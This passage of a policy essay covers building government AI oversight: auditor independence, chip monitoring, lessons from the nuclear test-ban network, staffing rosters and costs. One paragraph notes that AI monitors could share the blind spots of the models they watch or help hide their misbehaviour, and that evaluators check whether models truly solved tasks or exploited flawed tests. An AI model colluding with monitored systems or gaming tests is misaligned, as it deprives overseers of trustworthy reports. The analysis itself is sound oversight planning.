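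California's laws do not require developers to use the auditors, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law*. An auditing firm has little reason to hire and train people for customers who may never come. A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required outside audits, and firms could have spent the two years since preparing for them. Setting a date well in advance for audits to become compulsory, as Illinois has done, gives auditors a reason to recruit before they are needed.

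It also matters who hires the auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told the California Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Newsom's expert panel would let the state revoke an auditor's licence and asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Assigning auditors would remove much of the pressure and be easy to write into the rules now, before auditors and developers have formed long relationships.

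### Knowing what a data centre is running

Evaluators can test a model only if they know it exists. To enforce a limit on training, a government would also need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are and what they run. Very large data centres are relatively easy to find because they need a great deal of electricity. It is much harder to tell from outside whether their chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

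Inspectors could visit, engineers could attach monitoring devices to the cables between chips, or manufacturers could build the necessary features into the chips. Inspection could start soonest, because it needs trained people and a right of entry but no new hardware. Built-in features would take longest, since manufacturers would have to design them, test them against tampering and wait for new chips to replace old ones.

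A simple model shows how long the last step might take. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every g years, every new chip has the monitoring feature, and nobody retires an old one. After t years, the share of chips with the feature is

1 − 2^(−t/g).

If the stock of chips doubles every year, half of all chips have the feature after one year and three quarters after two. If design and testing take two years, a government that began today would reach three quarters in four years. The remaining quarter, every chip that existed when the new ones went on sale, would still be enough to train any model that was possible at that time. A government would have to monitor those older chips in some other way, and it could start doing so at once.

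### The test-ban network

Countries have built a monitoring system of this kind before, to detect nuclear explosions. An international group of scientists began designing one in 1976 and later organised worldwide trials in which countries exchanged seismic data. This work allowed negotiators to specify the network in detail in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The planned network had 337 facilities. Of these, 321 were stations to detect shock waves and sound or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and 16 were laboratories.

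Thirty years later, about nine in ten of those facilities are finished and certified. The rest are delayed partly by politics, because each station needs its host country's consent. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. On-site inspections can't begin until it enters into force.

The network has worked anyway. It detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, when the network was still far from complete, and every test North Korea has announced since. The organisation that runs it built stations and sent data to governments without waiting for the treaty to take effect. AI monitoring could start the same way, with the clusters whose owners or governments are willing.

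In one respect, however, AI training is harder to monitor than nuclear testing. Nuclear explosions produce the same kinds of signal as they did in 1996, so a monitoring station from 2000 is still useful. AI training methods change within months, so a device that can identify today's training runs may not be able to identify those of 2030.

### Lead times beside the pace of AI

If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every 120 days, a government that started now and took as long as its predecessors would see the following growth before it was ready:

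| What took the time | Approximate lead time | Doublings at 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | 16 |
| EU AI Office, from founding to the same powers | 30 months | 8 |
| UK institute, from first evaluations to over 100 technical staff | 29 months | 7 |
| California's auditor register, from law to deadline | 15 months | 4 |

Seven doublings are a factor of 128. An institute that based its hiring plan on the models of its founding year would be working on very different models by the time it was fully staffed. It would at least have tested models along the way, as the UK institute did. The AI Act, by contrast, took five years and provided no usable power over general-purpose models until the end.

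A government should therefore require less evidence before paying for staff than before ordering a shutdown. CNAS argues that waiting for comprehensive evidence is inadequate for many AI risks because countermeasures take time to develop. An official with the legal power can order a shutdown in an afternoon, so that decision can wait for strong evidence. If the government also waited for strong evidence before hiring, it wouldn't have its evaluators until two years after the evidence arrived.

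### Borrowing people and signing early

Borrowing staff is the quickest remedy. US agencies can lend employees to the centre without charge, and a federal law lets universities and some other organisations do the same. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists arrangements for guest researchers. But the Institute for Progress considers loans a stopgap that wouldn't be enough even for its $26 million version of the centre. The UK's science department also has an exchange programme for outside experts.

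Experts on a roster keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them. Before a crisis, the government checks their backgrounds, signs their contracts and gives them a secure way to communicate. It also has to list many more people than it needs. Suppose an emergency team requires ten experts and each person on the roster has a 40 percent chance of being free that day. To be 95 percent sure of getting ten, the government needs 36 names.

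Even 36 may be too few, since the calculation assumes that one person's availability doesn't depend on another's. If a breach involves several developers, their staff will all be busy at once, and an OpenAI employee would have a conflict of interest in assessing an incident at OpenAI for the government. The roster should therefore draw on many employers, including universities, and on retired specialists.

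Contracts signed in advance also save time in getting equipment and computing. A government could agree now on a price for emergency computing, or on which records a developer will hand over after an incident and in what format. Such contracts are much more useful if the supplier can already do the work. South Korea's laboratories could join the COVID-19 testing effort quickly in 2020 because they already had the machines and specialists.

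Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, would get information sooner. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown included outside monitors, and CalMatters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will commit to third-party monitoring. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have read the alert about the agents the same day, but might have misjudged it, as OpenAI's own staff did. The evaluator would also have needed to know whom to call in government and to be free to call without the company's permission.

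AI systems could do part of the reading. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem or the test was flawed. At ten hours per attempt, reading a hundred attempts would take 1,000 hours. If an AI monitor picked out the five most suspicious, reading those would take 50 hours. AI monitoring is the one remedy that might improve as fast as the models, but the monitor could share their blind spots or help to hide their misbehaviour. People would still have to read a random sample of the attempts it did not flag.

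### The cost of being ready

Evaluators are rarely idle between emergencies, because there is always another model to test, and the same tests help agencies decide which systems they can safely use. Without this routine work, the spending would be harder to justify. Suppose a fully equipped US centre costs $84 million a year, a serious AI disaster would cost $10 billion, and the centre's work would reduce that loss by a tenth, or $1 billion. If the centre did nothing else, it would be worth funding only if the chance of such a disaster were above 8.4 percent a year, which is a fairly demanding condition. The objection that taxpayers would be paying for idle experts is stronger against a unit that only responds to incidents, which should probably be small and rely on a roster.

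Public institutes also depend on the companies they are supposed to check. The UK's new biosecurity initiative has £165 million of public money and will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The initiative could hardly study frontier models without this access, but a programme that may get more from developers than from taxpayers will find it awkward to report that one of their models is dangerous. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become less reliable as transparency gets more expensive for the companies. A legal right of access would help more than extra money, because a developer couldn't withdraw it after a bad result.

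Losing staff to industry is the hardest problem to solve. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants it to recruit them for "tours of duty". Short tours are realistic, but if each person stays for two years and finding a successor takes six months, a fifth of posts will be empty on average. Hiring successors before people leave would close the gap, but the centre would have to pay two salaries during each handover.

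Tours of duty also create a conflict of interest, since an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may be reluctant to embarrass it. A waiting period before such a move would reduce this conflict but make the government post even less attractive. People who move from a developer into government can also come under suspicion, as the April dismissal shows. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, the director's former employer. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for one of a few companies, so a government that rules out former employees will have very few candidates.
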